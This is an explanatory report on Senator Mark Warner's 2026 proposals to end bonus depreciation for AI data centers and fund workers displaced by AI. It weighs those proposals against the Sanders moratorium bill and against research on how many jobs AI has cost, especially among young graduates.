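# Mark Warner's proposal to tax data centers and help workers displaced by AI

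## What Warner proposed and what became of it

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, proposed in 2026 that the United States collect more tax from the data centers that run artificial intelligence (AI) and spend the money on workers who lose their jobs to it. He raised the idea in an interview on March 25 and introduced two bills in the Senate on July 21, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054) and the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (S. 5055). Both would end a federal tax write-off for AI data centers, and S. 5055 would also, for five years, pay the extra revenue into a fund for workers. Both bills went to the Senate Finance Committee and will expire on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless the House and Senate pass them first.

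A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data and run online services. Data centers that run AI rely on graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once, and use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. A chatbot's answers usually come from a computer in a data center, which may be several states away from the user.

Many of those buildings are in Virginia, Warner's state. *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers* (Belmore, 2026) describes Northern Virginia, particularly Loudoun County, as having the largest concentration of data centers in the world. Residents there complain about noise, power and water use, and the terms on which local governments let operators in. In July, state lawmakers were considering repealing Virginia's long-running tax exemption for data centers, according to *Inside Sen. Mark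 Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026). Warner worked in technology before he became governor of Virginia and then a senator, and he is now vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

The write-off at issue is called bonus depreciation. It lets a business deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers from its taxable profit in the year it starts using the equipment, whereas the ordinary rules spread the deduction over several years. The total deduction is the same either way, so the company benefits by paying less tax now and more later.

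### The March remarks

Warner made his suggestion to the technology news site TechCrunch at the AI+DC Summit, a half-day conference that the news outlet Axios holds in Washington. He asked whether the companies that make AI chips, those that build AI models, or the employers that use the models should pay for the disruption. He concluded that data centers were the easiest place to collect the money. It could go to training nurses or to programs that teach people to use AI, and he wanted it to bring a "tangible benefit to communities." He had no bill and did not specify a tax rate or what the government would tax, such as profits, electricity, equipment or floor space.

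Warner's case for taxing data centers rests on how easily the tax could be collected, not on whether data centers are responsible for lost jobs. A data center has an address, a power meter and an owner whom the county already knows. An employer that stops hiring junior accountants because software does the work is much harder to identify, and taxing it would require deciding which vacancies AI had closed. Warner expects much of the damage to take that form. According to Belmore, he told Virginia reporters in July that the government should count the positions companies never offer because of automation as well as the jobs they cut. The purpose clause of S. 5055 reflects the same preference for an easily collected tax, tying the money to AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly."

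Taxing data centers is convenient, but the companies that pay the tax are not necessarily the ones that displace workers. A data center's owner owes the tax whether its machines replace accountants or forecast the weather, and a firm that lays off its accountants may not own a data center.

The proposal was also vague about how the money would be spent. "Communities" most naturally means places near data centers, and some of those already direct the tax money themselves. Henrico County, outside Richmond, puts its data center tax money into housing. People who lose work to AI, however, may live anywhere, and a program for retraining nurses in Ohio does nothing for a family in Loudoun County that can hear the cooling fans. In March Warner spoke as though the same money could serve both groups. By July he had largely separated them. S. 5055 lists six groups of workers who would get priority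 for help, and people who live near data centers are not one of them.

Warner's remarks at the summit suggest he had public anger in mind as well as public need. He bet the audience that unemployment among recent college graduates, 9 percent by his figure, would reach 30 or 35 percent before 2028, according to Axios's takeaways from the event (2026). He also pointed to data showing that Americans disliked AI more than they disliked ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. As Axios reported in *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026), he warned that AI companies that ignored how people felt would get "blown away by both the left and the right's pitchforks." On that view, a tax with visible benefits would partly protect the industry by giving voters a reason to accept data centers. Warner did not say this outright, but it fits with his comments on a more drastic remedy proposed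 that day.

### The moratorium he rejected

On March 25, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, announced a bill that would stop AI data center construction nationwide. Asked on stage about a moratorium, Warner replied, "That would be idiocy" (Axios, *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"*, 2026).

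Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate as S. 4214. From the day it became law, the bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers, including work already under way, but existing centers could keep running as they are. It would cover any site that its owner uses to develop or operate AI models at scale. It would also cover any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 15,000 American homes, and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. A site that met this second test would be covered even if its owner denied using it for AI.

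The bill has no end date. The pause would last until Congress passed one or more further laws, and the list of what those laws must do is long:

- Federal officials would review and approve AI products before their release.
- Workers would share in the economic gains, and the government would have policies in place to prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers could not raise consumers' electric bills, worsen climate change or receive any government subsidy. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could refuse them.

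One of the laws would also have to state explicitly that it ends the moratorium. Sanders complained at the launch that Congress was "way behind" on AI. If he is right, a pause that only Congress can lift might last for years. That is a serious defect if the pause is meant to be short, but less serious if it is meant as leverage, because companies that wanted to build would have a reason to press for the safeguards.

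The sponsors' reasons went well beyond jobs. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presented the pause as a way to "give democracy a chance to catch up." Sanders objected to a handful of billionaires making decisions that would reshape the economy and the future of humanity. Ocasio-Cortez blamed the absence of federal law for harms already under way, including government surveillance with AI tools, sexually explicit deepfakes and higher electric bills near data centers.

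Warner objected to a moratorium on data centers because he thought nobody could undo the technology, and he called the idea that Congress could do so "a ridiculous premise." He also argued that "a data center moratorium simply means China is going to move quicker." Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had at least partly anticipated the concern about China. S. 4214 would forbid the export of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without comparable safeguards, and Sanders's office said the ban would stop a global race.

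That reply is only a partial answer. An export ban would slow a country that depends on American hardware, but it would not affect chips that a rival makes for itself, and American construction would stop in the meantime. The findings in Sanders's bill cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head two of the leading AI developers, as willing to slow down. But both made this conditional on other countries slowing down too, and Warner doubts that China would.

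The argument about China can also be used against Warner, though with less force. A tax that makes American data centers more expensive gives companies some reason to build elsewhere. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, say the bills he later wrote could drive AI investment overseas. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the tax. A company that loses a timing advantage can still build in Virginia, which a moratorium would prevent.

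Sanders and Warner have a deeper disagreement than the one over China, about how to handle job losses. Sanders wants laws in place to prevent displacement before construction resumes. Warner largely assumes displacement will happen and wants to pay for dealing with its effects. They also differ over subsidies. S. 4214 would bar them for any data center built after the pause, while Warner told the Senate in July that "those subsidies should come with conditions."

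Warner's side of this dispute had an easier time in Congress than with local governments. Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities that had enacted moratoriums by March, with proposals advancing in 12 states. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found both Democrats and Republicans leading these efforts. The policy director of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, told the paper that most people dismissed the group's October 2025 call for a national pause out of hand; within months, a senator had taken up the idea. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, whom her office named in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

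Likely Democratic presidential candidates mostly avoided taking a position on Sanders's push to pause AI when Axios asked them about it in August (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna of California favored a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill on data centers but would not comment on Sanders's idea of halting AI itself.

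### From a commission to two tax bills

Two weeks before the summit, Warner had taken a much more cautious approach. On March 11, he and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (S. 4046), which would set up a commission to determine what Congress should do about AI and the economy. The leaders of the two parties in Congress would appoint its ten voting members. If one party controls both chambers, six would come from the majority side and four from the minority. Four deputy cabinet secretaries would be nonvoting members.

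The commission would have seven months to estimate how AI will change employment in each industry over five and ten years, and to say how confident it is in the figures. It would also have to forecast federal revenue over the same periods and comment on whether AI is likely to raise or lower it. The revenue forecast is a shrewd requirement because the federal government gets much of its money from taxes on wages, so a large shift from paid workers to machines could shrink revenue just as more people need help. In a final report due within 13 months, the commission would recommend legislation on retraining, unemployment insurance and taxation.

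Unlike a tax, the commission attracted support from technology companies with a stake in what data centers cost. Warner's office listed Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM among the endorsers in *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026). Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, both of California, introduced a House version on April 21, as Jacobs's office announced in *Rep. Jacobs, Rep. Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026).

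Warner did not wait for the commission's advice. He chose what to tax two weeks after proposing the study and wrote the tax four months after that. Even if S. 4046 had become law on the day he introduced it, the commission's recommendations on taxation would have arrived in April 2027.

It came as part of a package that he called "A Framework for America's AI Future." Warner's office, in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), set out six new bills:

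| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S. 5054) | Deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers that lack a high environmental rating; make large data centers report their electricity and water use |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act (S. 5055) | Deny bonus depreciation to all AI data centers and put the revenue into a fund for workers |
| AI AGENT Act | Let trusted AI agents, programs that act online for a user, work on the major platforms, and oblige them to serve the user's interests |
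| SAFE AI Act | Test whether AI models can produce sexual images of children or of people who have not consented; bar federal agencies from buying those that can |
| PHD Talent Act | Help universities build faster routes from undergraduate study to doctorates in fields such as AI |
| Secure AI Development Act | Require security testing of the most advanced AI models before companies deploy them |

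In March, Warner talked as though he might create a new tax on data centers. His two bills would instead end an existing tax break and leave the ordinary deductions in place. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bills would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, before counting any effect on the size of the economy.

In his prepared floor speech, which his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), Warner also did not say that the tax would pay for the fund for workers. He discussed tax breaks for data centers and the fund in separate passages. The connection appears in his office's press release and in the text of S. 5055.

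Unlike workers, the communities that host data centers would mainly get information from Warner's package. Under S. 5054, the operator of any data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more would have to report each year how much water and electricity it used each month, where the water came from, what backup generators it keeps and how far its buildings must be from their neighbors. Operators of new data centers would have to submit estimates 180 days before opening. The penalty could reach $50,000 a day for negligently failing to report and $100,000 for doing so knowingly. The bill would also void any nondisclosure agreement that interfered with those reports.

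Some of what Warner told reporters about the bill goes further than its text. Belmore quotes him complaining that residents "may not know what the local government has given up" to attract a data center, and calling for operators to reveal their nondisclosure agreements before any such deal. But the required reports do not cover tax concessions, and S. 5054 lets operators keep agreements that hide anything outside the reports, so the bill would not stop a county from granting a tax break in secret. Belmore also describes the proposal as requiring data centers to use clean power and not to add to consumers' electric bills. S. 5054 requires neither, and an operator that raised its neighbors' bills would still comply if it filed its figures on time.

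The endorsements had changed since March. Warner's office named three environmental groups as supporters of S. 5054: the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, the Sierra Club and the Virginia League of Conservation Voters. For S. 5055, it named two job-training specialists from Washington think tanks, Veronica Goodman of the Center for American Progress and Shalin Jyotishi of New America. Jyotishi had also backed the commission. In the July announcement, none of the technology companies that had praised the commission endorsed either tax bill.

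### Where the bills stand

Both tax bills are with the Senate Finance Committee, according to the bill-tracking site PolicySoup's *S. 5054 (119th) Congressional Activities* and *S. 5055 (119th) Congressional Activities*. Warner introduced them alone. At the end of August another tracker, PolicyRisk, still showed no cosponsors and no votes for S. 5055, and PolicySoup listed no committee activity on it beyond the referral. Those listings date from the summer, and senators can cosponsor a bill at any time, but a tax bill with no cosponsors from either party has very little chance of a hearing, especially in a Senate with a Republican majority. The moratorium bill's prospects there are no better. Sanders also introduced it alone, and it went to the Commerce Committee, as did the commission bill.

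Warner won a fourth Senate term on November 3, defeating the Republican Bert Mizusawa, according to the unofficial results in Potomac Local News' *Mark Warner wins fourth Senate term, defeating Bert Mizusawa* (2026). He has said the term will be his last, as Pope (2026) reported in *Warner wins handily in what he says will be his last term*. Curi described AI as a defining issue of his campaign, but the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the tax, which was one item in a package of six bills.

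Bills that have not passed both chambers expire when a Congress ends, and their cosponsors do not carry over. To revive S. 5054 and S. 5055 after January 3, Warner would have to reintroduce them under new numbers, and the Senate would refer them to committee again.

The Constitution also requires bills that raise revenue to begin in the House. Senators get around this by attaching their tax measures to a bill the House has already passed, so Warner's idea is most likely to pass as part of someone else's larger tax bill. If that were a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, the change to bonus depreciation would probably qualify, but the disclosure rules probably would not, because reconciliation is for measures that change federal spending or revenue.

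Even if the Senate became friendlier to the proposal, President Donald Trump could veto it. His term runs until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. At the March summit, Axios pressed Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, on both jobs and rising costs. He kept returning to the president's pledge to protect consumers from higher energy prices.

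## How many jobs AI has cost so far

Some Americans have probably lost their jobs to AI, but too few to raise the national unemployment rate, and nobody has a reliable count. Employers have blamed AI for about 214,000 announced job cuts since 2023. There is more worrying evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people into the occupations most open to automation by AI. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations has fallen well behind employment of other people their age. Economists disagree about how much of that gap AI caused.

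### Warner's forecast for graduates

Warner bet the Axios audience that graduate unemployment would reach 30 or 35 percent. He had made much the same bet a day earlier at the Hill and Valley Forum, another Washington conference, where he said it would happen within two years. His starting figure of 9 percent looks too high; *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years* (Munis, 2026) put the rate at 5.6 percent. In February he had been vaguer about timing. *Sen. Warner seeks national edge on AI* (Egitto, 2026) reported that he expected severe economic disruption over the next "two to five to seven years."

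The unemployment rate for recent graduates has edged down so far. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which tracks recent graduates separately, put it at 5.2 percent in its latest update, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a November report on a local news site. For Warner to win, the rate would have to rise almost sixfold by early 2028. Even in April 2020, the worst month of the pandemic, national unemployment was just under 15 percent.

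*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in earlier years. Summer is the hardest season for new graduates because so many start looking for work at once. The paper used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left school. The summer of 2026 did not stand out from earlier summers. Recent graduates' position also did not worsen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

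Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. That raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but they again found no significant increase in 2026. The survey reaches fairly few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest rise, but not a rise toward 30 percent.

Warner could lose his bet and still be right that many graduates are worse off, because the unemployment rate does not measure the quality of the jobs people find. A graduate who trained as a programmer and now waits tables counts as employed. The New York Fed's update put 42.5 percent of recent graduates in jobs that do not usually require a degree. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment among graduates from the most AI-exposed majors had fallen by 5 percentage points and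 their earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

Recent graduates now have a higher unemployment rate than workers in general, which reverses the old pattern. Many of them blame AI, but economists are less sure, as Gaines (2026) reported in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*. One reason for doubt is that the reversal dates to early 2019, almost four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Olson (2026) in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*. The gap was the widest on record when he wrote in June, so AI may have widened it after something else caused it.

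National figures show no surge in unemployment either. The rate fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, it fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent.

Those declines make the job market look healthier than it is. Rainey (2026) noted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force shrank by about 1 million people over the year. The bureau's figures show 913,000 fewer people unemployed and 123,000 fewer employed, so the unemployment rate fell because people stopped working or looking for work. Retirement and lower immigration could produce that pattern as easily as AI could, and the monthly report does not separate these causes.

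### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The most direct count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the employer's stated reason. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71 percent more than in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). But the total for the first 11 months of the year, 692,510, was 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025.

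AI's share of that smaller total has grown quickly. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November, which was 21 percent of the total and 160 percent more than a year earlier. They have blamed it for 214,218 cuts since 2023, when Challenger began tracking AI separately. These figures appear in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a summary of the report by the Chinese financial site 中财网. Even the larger number is only about one cut for every 760 people now employed, spread over nearly four years.

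Job cuts attributed to AI may have begun to spread beyond technology companies in November. Employers attributed 28 percent of that month's cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the employers citing AI now included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies. However, cuts attributed to AI jumped from roughly 1,300 in October to 20,992 in November, so a few large announcements can dominate the count, and one month is weak evidence of a trend.

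Challenger's count can also be too high or too low. It records planned cuts, some of which stretch over years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Some employers may cite AI because it sounds better than weak sales, a practice that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called "AI-washing," according to Munis. The count also misses companies that quietly stop hiring, and small firms often lay people off without any public statement.

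A survey of workers suggests a much larger number. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,250 American workers in July and August. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of everyone now employed would be nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times Challenger's count. But 3 percent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, so a few mistaken answers would change the national figure by hundreds of thousands. About 9 percent of the sample credited AI with a promotion, and 6 percent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI.

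Workers and employers each see only part of the cause. An employee may blame AI for a layoff that the company would have made anyway, while a manager may call a layoff "restructuring" when software made it possible. The estimates differ too much for Congress to use them to decide how large a fund should be, but individual workers would not have to prove that AI caused their job loss to get help from Warner's fund.

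### The gap among young workers

Most economists who study AI's effect on jobs rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, which they call exposure, and compare employment in high- and low-ranked occupations over time. They ignore the reasons employers give for job cuts. One widely used ranking, by Eloundou and colleagues, is based on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. It counts a task in full if the model could at least halve the time the task takes, and as half a task if that would require extra software. An occupation can therefore rank as highly exposed before any employer in it has used AI.

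The best-known comparison, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), followed individual workers month by month in payroll data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It found that among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in occupations exposed to AI had dropped 16 percent relative to other occupations, after adjusting for shocks that hit a whole firm.

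*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) extends the records to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19 percent. That figure uses a simpler measure than the earlier 16 percent figure. By the simpler measure, the gap was 15 percent a year before.

The 19 percent figure compares young workers' employment in two groups of occupations and is not a count of lost jobs. From November 2022 to June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were about 89 at the end, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had kept pace with the rest. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

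Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread displacement across the economy. Employers created the gap more by hiring fewer young people than by dismissing them, which is why it can be large even though Challenger's layoff count is modest.

Several findings do suggest that AI contributes to the gap. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where AI mostly assists workers.

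But the same researchers warn that they have not shown AI to be the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, so it may partly reflect a general slump in demand for graduates, which would hit many of the exposed occupations hardest. Some of the gap opened before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also bigger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the estimates that allow for changes in a firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

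Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern in public data from the Current Population Survey. They found almost no relative decline among young workers in exposed occupations up to June 2025, then a decline of about 12 percent from July 2025 to September 2026. The number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed, and the relative decline came from growth in the comparison groups. When they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the estimate shrank to about 2 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero.

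Data on how people actually use AI offers only a limited solution to the problem with exposure rankings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes figures on the work tasks people bring to them. When Meng and Chen used those figures to rank occupations, they estimated the recent decline at about 7 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Anthropic's own researchers found tentative evidence of slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). The figures cover only one company's products, and they do not show whether employers then hired fewer people.

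Edlich and Slok (2026), writing for the asset manager Apollo, used Anthropic's data but reached a different conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth in the most exposed occupations dropped by 6.7 percent after 2023, with the steepest effects on low earners. They detected no effect on employment, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a change in employment but little in base pay. The results may differ partly because the studies looked at different groups. Comparing whole occupations can hide a decline in employment among their youngest workers. If Edlich and Slok are right, counting lost jobs misses much of the harm, because the people affected are still employed.

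### The workforce as a whole

Studies of the entire workforce have found little disruption, and they conflict with the payroll research less than the headlines suggest. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing many people, these shares should change unusually fast as they left some occupations for others. Using monthly data from November 2022, the lab's researchers compared the changes with those that accompanied earlier technologies such as the personal computer, according to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people's jobs*.

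Datamation reported in *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) that the mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this difference began before AI was common at work. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had also stayed fairly steady. Unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*. Those results date from October 2025. Meng and Chen found that most of the survey decline came after mid-2025, so the Yale study may have come too early to catch it. A fall limited to people in their early twenties would also be hard to detect in any study of the whole workforce.

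A newer dashboard shows only a small overall effect by mid-2026. Employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 0.2 percent lower in June than a year before, while employment in the least exposed grew by 0.6 percent, according to Nela Richardson of ADP Research, which runs the dashboard with the Stanford team.

California's unemployment insurance claims give a more detailed picture of people who have lost work. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched these claims to how exposed each claimant's occupation is to AI. They found no statewide surge in AI-related layoffs through May 2026. But among college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations, claims rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high. The same happened in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries.

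AI would probably displace workers in those places first. But technology companies also hired heavily there during the pandemic and then cut back, so the California data could reflect either AI or those cutbacks. The unemployment claims also leave out most graduates who never got a first job, because unemployment insurance generally requires previous earnings.

### Separating AI from other causes

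Suppose an accounting firm hired 20 graduates in 2022, then bought software that drafts routine reports, and hired 10 graduates in 2026. It laid nobody off. The software may now do work that junior accountants used to do, but the firm might have hired only 10 graduates even without it. Many firms hired more people than they needed in 2022, during the boom after the pandemic. Interest rates then rose, clients cut their spending, and the firm's accountants stayed in their jobs because other firms had stopped hiring too, which left fewer vacancies for graduates to fill.

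Comparing junior accountants with young nurses, whose work is less exposed to AI, would not show whether AI reduced the accountants' employment, because a slump in business spending hurts accounting firms far more than hospitals. Senior accountants are a better comparison, since a slump in accounting should affect them too. But firms often respond to hard times by cutting hiring before they lay off staff, so junior employment would fall relative to senior employment even without AI.

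Meng and Chen showed that this happens. They applied today's ranking of industries by exposure to generative AI to the periods around the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, before the technology existed. Each period begins before the downturn and runs into the recovery. The figures below are their estimates of the change in employment in 21 states, converted to percentages. The last row shows how far young workers in exposed industries fell behind after allowing for the other three groups.

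| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative loss for the young in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

Young workers' relative employment fell about as much in two periods before generative AI as it has recently. That weakens the case that AI caused the recent gap, but does not rule it out. The recent decline did not follow a recession, as the earlier two did, and the researchers found no decline as large in other periods without a downturn. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier periods, but recently their employment seems to have held steady or grown. So something unusual has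 happened to young workers since 2022, although a delayed correction of the hiring boom could account for some of it.

Comparing similar employers would help separate the two explanations. For example, two accounting firms might be the same size, serve the same kinds of clients and have hired equally heavily in 2022, but only one bought AI software. If both cut junior hiring equally, the software was probably not the reason. If only the buyer cut it, and did so after the purchase, AI is the more likely cause. The test is imperfect, because a firm already planning to save on staff may be more inclined to buy the software.

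Researchers have begun to make such comparisons, with mixed results. As Meng and Chen recount, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline in early-career employment that they could tie to adoption. Baird and colleagues associated Copilot, an AI coding tool, with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. A national answer would require records that link each employer's use of AI to the people it hires, replaces and lets go, which the United States does not routinely collect.

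### Warner's attempts to get better data

Warner had tried to fill that gap before he proposed the tax. In November 2025 he and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require big companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish a report on what they filed. Mandatory reports would be more complete than Challenger's tally of announcements, but they would still depend on employers' own explanations for the layoffs. A company might overstate AI's role to impress investors or understate it to avoid bad publicity.

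Warner and Hawley followed the bill with a letter on March 6, 2026, which seven other senators from both parties signed. It asked the Department of Labor, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to surveys they already run. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI's Impact* (2026) gives the full text, which makes a specific request for each of three surveys:

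- The Current Population Survey would carry supplements about AI and the tasks people do at work.
- The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which asks employers about vacancies and departures, would ask how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to their use of AI. It would also record the occupations and pay of people who join and leave.
- The National Longitudinal Survey would recruit a new group of young Americans and follow them for years.

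The change to the turnover survey would help most, because the survey already covers hiring as well as layoffs. If the accounting firm were in the sample, the government could learn which jobs the firm had stopped filling and whether it attributed that to its software. Following a new group of young people would show whether a bad start damages a career, but only after many years.

The letter does not bind the agencies, but it did point them to a statement accompanying their 2026 funding law, in which Congress encouraged the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's effect on jobs. In August the bureau published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). An official ranking could stop researchers from reaching different answers merely because they used different lists, but it would not record what employers did.

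On April 30, Warner and Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced the Workforce Transparency Act. It would create a voluntary channel for companies and public bodies to give the Department of Labor data on how people use AI, including the tasks involved, where users are and how use changes over time. Contributors would have to anonymize and aggregate their data first, and the department would publish the results.

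Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Brynjolfsson all support the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026). If the AI companies took part, researchers could rely less on what Anthropic chooses to publish. But aggregated data would probably not let anyone match one employer's use of AI to its hiring, and companies with embarrassing figures could decline to take part. Like the tax bills, this bill and the one with Hawley will expire in January unless Congress passes them.

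## How Warner's bills would tax AI data centers

Both of the bills Warner introduced in July would stop AI data centers from using bonus depreciation, so their owners would deduct the cost of equipment over several years instead of all at once. Neither bill contains a new tax. The Treasury would collect a lot of money in the first few years and give most of it back through later deductions. For a profitable company, the lasting cost would be about 2 percent of the price of its servers.

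### How bonus depreciation works

A business ordinarily deducts the cost of computers over five years, office furniture over seven and a commercial building over 39. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), whose staff estimate the cost of tax bills for Congress, set out these schedules in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren.

Bonus depreciation is available for most property depreciated over 20 years or less, which excludes a data center's shell but includes much of what is inside. The accounting firm BDO's guide *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know* lists cooling systems, electrical systems and AI hardware among the parts that could qualify. *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* (2026), written by two tax advisers for Bloomberg Government, puts equipment at up to 70 percent of a facility's cost in some cases.

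Businesses could deduct 100 percent from late 2017 to the end of 2022. The deduction then fell by 20 percentage points a year, to 40 percent for 2025. The tax law of July 4, 2025 permanently restored the full deduction for property that businesses acquire after January 19 of that year. The Joint Committee estimated that this would cost $362.7 billion over ten years, with 72 percent of the cost in the first five.

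Businesses in every industry can use the write-off. Technology corporations deducted $128.8 billion this way in 2022, about a fifth of the total for corporations that pay the corporate income tax. Warner's bills would keep the general rule but make an exception for data centers.

### Which property would lose the write-off

Both bills would exclude "any property used in an AI data center" from bonus depreciation. S. 5054 defines an AI data center as a structure, or group of structures, dedicated to running computing and network equipment and to storing, processing and moving data. It must contain at least one graphics processing unit, and at least 20 percent of it must be used to develop or operate AI. S. 5055 has the same test.

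"Any property" covers more than AI chips. An owner would also lose the write-off on chillers, transformers and ordinary servers in the same building, and on new servers installed in a building that opened ten years ago.

The 20 percent threshold is the weakest part of the definition, because neither bill explains what to measure. Suppose a data center has 900 ordinary server racks that draw 10 kilowatts each and 100 AI racks that draw 90 kilowatts each. The AI racks make up 10 percent of the total but use half of the electricity. The center would escape the tax if the Treasury counted racks but owe it if the Treasury counted power. The law firm King & Spalding warns in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that developers may not know how to do the calculation. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) make a similar complaint in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten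 US AI Investment* and expect the bill to be hard to administer without further regulations.

Regulations could fix much of this. Operators already meter their electricity, so the Treasury could choose that measure and avoid most arguments about floor space. Other gaps are harder to close:

- A cloud company rents computers to thousands of customers and may not know which of them are running AI. The bills borrow a broad definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers systems that make predictions or recommendations, so a retailer's product suggestions might count.
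- AI's share of a building can change from month to month, and the bills set no date for measuring it.
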